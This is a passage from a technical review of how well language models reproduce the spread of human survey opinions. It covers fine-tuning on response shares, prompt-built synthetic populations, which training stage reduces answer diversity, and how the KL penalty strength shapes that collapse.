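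The regression raised agreement by an average of 16.3%, and one to ten survey distributions were often enough to fit it. But on the World Values Survey, nine of the fifteen corrected scores without a group in the prompt are exactly 80.3%, across different models and ways of asking. Most likely, the regression gave every option the same share in those cases, regardless of the model's answers. If so, part of the improvement shows only that an even spread scores better than a collapsed model.

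These models date from 2024, and the later studies mostly use small open models. Much less is known about how well the leading models of late 2026 match real groups.

### Fine-tuning on survey shares

A developer who has survey results can train a model on them directly. Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, so that its probabilities for the answer letters matched the share of respondents who chose each answer in OpinionQA. Jo compared this with adjusting the original model's temperature, which cannot change which answers the model considers more likely than others.

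| Method | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| Best single temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, on questions outside the training set | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last method needs the survey answer to each question in advance, so it is a benchmark, not a practical alternative. Changing one temperature gave more than half the improvement that fine-tuning did. The rest must come from learning which answers people prefer. Training on one topic also helped on others in nearly every case, and training on politics or COVID-19 especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

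The free-form task was harder. Before training, none of the model's answers matched any of the people's answers on about 30% of the *Family Feud* questions. Training reduced this to 20% on new questions, but the average total variation was still 0.67. Training on this task also had side effects, as the model often stopped jokes before the punchline and broke off about a third of its short stories. Training on the opinion questions didn't change the model's conversation but made it less accurate on factual multiple-choice questions.

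Jo's comparison leaves out a simple alternative: using the survey data without a model. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) include it in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people from five large surveys and used them to estimate how subgroups of the same age, sex, politics and so on answered in the full survey.

The method has two stages. The first fits the model's probabilities to the share of each subgroup in the sample that gave each answer. These shares are noisy for small subgroups, so the second stage uses differences between subgroups. It estimates how a characteristic, such as living in a town or the countryside, shifts the answers by comparing many pairs of subgroups that differ only in that characteristic. It then trains the model so that its prediction for the smaller subgroup in a pair equals its prediction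 for the larger one plus the shift. This assumes that a characteristic has much the same effect in every subgroup, which is often only roughly true. The table gives the averages over the five surveys for Qwen3-32B.

| Estimate | Wasserstein distance (not rescaled) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 0.942 | 0.238 |
| Sample shares, no model | 0.135 | 0.012 |
| Model fitted to the sample shares | 0.119 | 0.012 |
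| Both stages | 0.103 | 0.008 |

The untrained model reproduced groups' views far less accurately than a modest survey did. Ordinary fine-tuning barely improved on the sample it learned from, but the two-stage method came closer to the full survey than the sample did in at least 94% of subgroups. Huang and colleagues estimate that the two-stage method could reduce the number of people a survey needs by 53% to 69%.

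In a harder test, on questions or countries that were absent from training, the two-stage method reduced the Jensen–Shannon figure by 43%, from 0.313 to 0.177. The reduction was 97% when the model had a sample of answers to the same question, so fine-tuning is much better at refining existing survey results than at predicting answers without them.

The first stage also supports the view that collapse in RLHF comes from the target, not the direction of the KL divergence. Its loss uses the same direction as RLHF, yet the model closely reproduced the sample shares.

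### Building a population out of prompts

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a country's opinions without survey answers or fine-tuning. For each question, a language model chooses relevant characteristics, such as religion or education. The method combines these into groups, estimates each group's size from public statistics, and removes implausible combinations. It then generates an imaginary member of each group and several points of view that such people might hold. A model answers the survey question once from each point of view, and the method averages its probabilities within each group and then across groups.

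The test used 28,763 country–question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. The table below gives the results as Jensen–Shannon distances. It includes Modular Pluralism, an older method that averages the answers of models trained on texts from different communities.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
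| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| New method, groups weighted by population | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| New method, groups weighted equally | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

Although the estimate is for a whole population, equal weights beat population weights on every model, by at most 0.008. Wu and colleagues found that the model's predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so population weights gave worse predictions more influence. The estimated group sizes are also unreliable, because the method multiplies the shares for age, religion and so on as if these traits were unrelated. A developer with accurate predictions for every group should still weight them by population.

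Generating several points of view per group mattered much more. In the countries where the researchers could also check individual groups, generating only one raised Qwen2.5-7B's distance from each country's answers from 0.211 to 0.314, and its distance from the groups' own answers from 0.267 to 0.381. The improvement from using several therefore did not come only from errors cancelling out in the national total.

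The remaining errors are large. With natural logarithms, always giving the majority's answer to an 80/20 question also scores 0.27. Part of the advantage over a plain prompt may come from the measurement. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. If this applied to the recorded probabilities, it would turn an 80/20 split into more than 99.999% for the likelier answer. Averaging over many points of view restores some of the spread, which a single prompt cannot do.

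They also compared their method with fine-tuning on response shares from other survey questions. Fine-tuning did clearly better on Mistral-7B (0.217 against 0.292, where lower is better) and worse on the other three models. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.539, worse than the plain prompt. That looks more like a failed training run than a limit of fine-tuning, since Huang and colleagues found that similar training improved all three of their models.

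### Which stage of training narrows the answers

If the penalty were the main cause of collapse, most of the narrowing should happen during preference training. Researchers can check whether it does, because some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models 96 short questions, 20 times each, and measured how far their answers were from those of 105 other models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the distance fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 during supervised fine-tuning, then to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 92% of the total fall, and the model's own answers became less varied as the distance fell.

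Other models show a different pattern. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step, in story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the answers to 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning, which is partly desirable when a question has a true answer.

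The training data may explain the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through the same stages. When the examples for supervised fine-tuning came from only two other models, the variety of answers dropped sharply at that stage. With examples from many sources, the sharpest drop came during DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse and can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers, depending on the model and the data.

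The fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference policy, so a strong KL penalty preserves any narrowing from supervised fine-tuning. This fits another result from the Olmo 3 study, in which reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reversed a small part of the narrowing from DPO.

These studies all measure variety. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) comes closer to measuring agreement, because it compares models with responses that people wrote. It first fitted models to those responses, then applied DPO using preference pairs in which people wrote both responses. DPO moved the models' output away from the human responses in all four combinations of model and dataset. Without that first step, DPO moved the output closer to them in three of the four.

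The formula for the KL optimum predicts the first result, because it counts people's views twice when the reference policy already reflects them, once in that policy and again in the reward. Even at β = 1, if the reference policy matches a population split 80/20, the optimal policy splits 94/6. However, the experiment does not measure shares of opinion, because what people write is not the same as what they prefer. Yao, Cai and colleagues did compare models with national surveys, and found that models trained with DPO were further from every country's answers than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they did not vary the penalty.

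### Annotators, reward models and prompts

Annotators may also prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes 2025 research in which annotators favoured responses to which a base model assigned high probability, even among equally correct ones. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would also learn this bias.

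The size of its effect depends on the penalty. Suppose annotators' choices add c · ln π_ref(y) to the reward u(y) that a response would otherwise earn. The KL optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) exp(u(y)/β).

Suppose a reference policy gives two equally good answers 90% and 10% of the time, and the typicality bias is c = 0.05. After training, the split becomes 91/9 with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, and 96/4 with β = 0.1. Typicality bias therefore has a larger effect when the penalty is weaker, so the effects of the two don't simply add up.

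Verbalized sampling is a prompting method designed to avoid this bias. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this works, it shows that the model can still produce varied answers, but not whether annotators or the penalty had made it stop doing so. The gap that Kambhatla and colleagues found between stated shares and sampled answers could also have either cause.

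*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) offers some evidence that annotators' taste is not the whole explanation. Post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they judged other texts. If models had mainly learned to prefer familiar text, one might expect their judgements to change as well.

Errors in the reward model can also wrongly favour one answer, and a small β magnifies these errors. But collapse can occur without them, as it did in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with two equally rewarded numbers, where the reward was exact.

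Prompts explain less of the gap between models' and people's answers than training does. In Huang and colleagues' study, rephrasing a question changed untrained models' answers by an average divergence of only about 0.013, while the distance from people's answers was more than 0.2, although the study calls these models highly sensitive to wording. In the Olmo 3 study, stopping the model from reasoning before it answered made its answers less accurate but no more varied, which suggests that the loss of variety is in the trained weights.

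### Experiments that change the penalty

Dierking and colleagues come closest to isolating the strength of the penalty. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism, and trained models to favour one side. They applied RLHF to Llama-3.1 and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini at several penalty strengths. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

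With a weaker penalty, the favoured side became more dominant, and after the same number of training steps the models were worse at taking the other side on request. Often they could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side. Brief training on that identification task restored both abilities in Llama-3.1 from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept favouring the same side by default. A stronger penalty can therefore help a model serve people outside the majority if they say what they want. But supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty, damaged the same abilities.

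The experiment does not test matching, because every question had only one preferred answer. A policy that matched such labels would give that answer every time.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a second penalty for the distribution of viewpoints. Write p for the shares of viewpoints in the policy's answers and q for the shares that the developer wants. The objective becomes

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ KL(p ‖ q),

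where γ is the strength of the new penalty. They prove that it changes how often each viewpoint appears but leaves the distribution of wordings within a viewpoint as ordinary RLHF would have it. This avoids the problem that entropy penalties have with opinions that can be worded in many ways.

For two viewpoints, the trained model's log-odds are a weighted average of the RLHF optimum's log-odds, with weight β/(β + γ), and the target's, with weight γ/(β + γ). In the running example, with an even reference policy, β = 0.1 and an 80/20 target, the model gives the majority's view in 99.95% of answers at γ = 0.1, 93% at γ = 1 and 82% at γ = 10. The new penalty (γ) therefore has to be about a hundred times as strong as the old one (β) to reproduce the split closely.

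In two preliminary experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the model's viewpoints closer to a chosen target while training raised the reward on a different value. To reduce sampling, the method compared the target with the mix of views across all relevant prompts. A model could therefore match the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. The developers chose the target themselves, so the experiments show that the method can control viewpoints but don't show that it can reproduce those of a real group.

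No published experiment appears to have changed only the penalty and then compared the model's answers with the share of a real population that gives each answer. Slocum and colleagues changed only the entropy weight but had no survey to compare with, and the survey studies did not vary the penalty. Jo's temperature test roughly indicates what such an experiment might find, because for one-letter answers a higher entropy weight has the same effect on the optimum as a higher temperature. In his small model, the best single temperature removed about a quarter of the distance between the model's answers and the public's. Correcting most of the remaining error would require changes that a single temperature cannot make, such as changing which answers the model prefers or adjusting the spread separately for each question.
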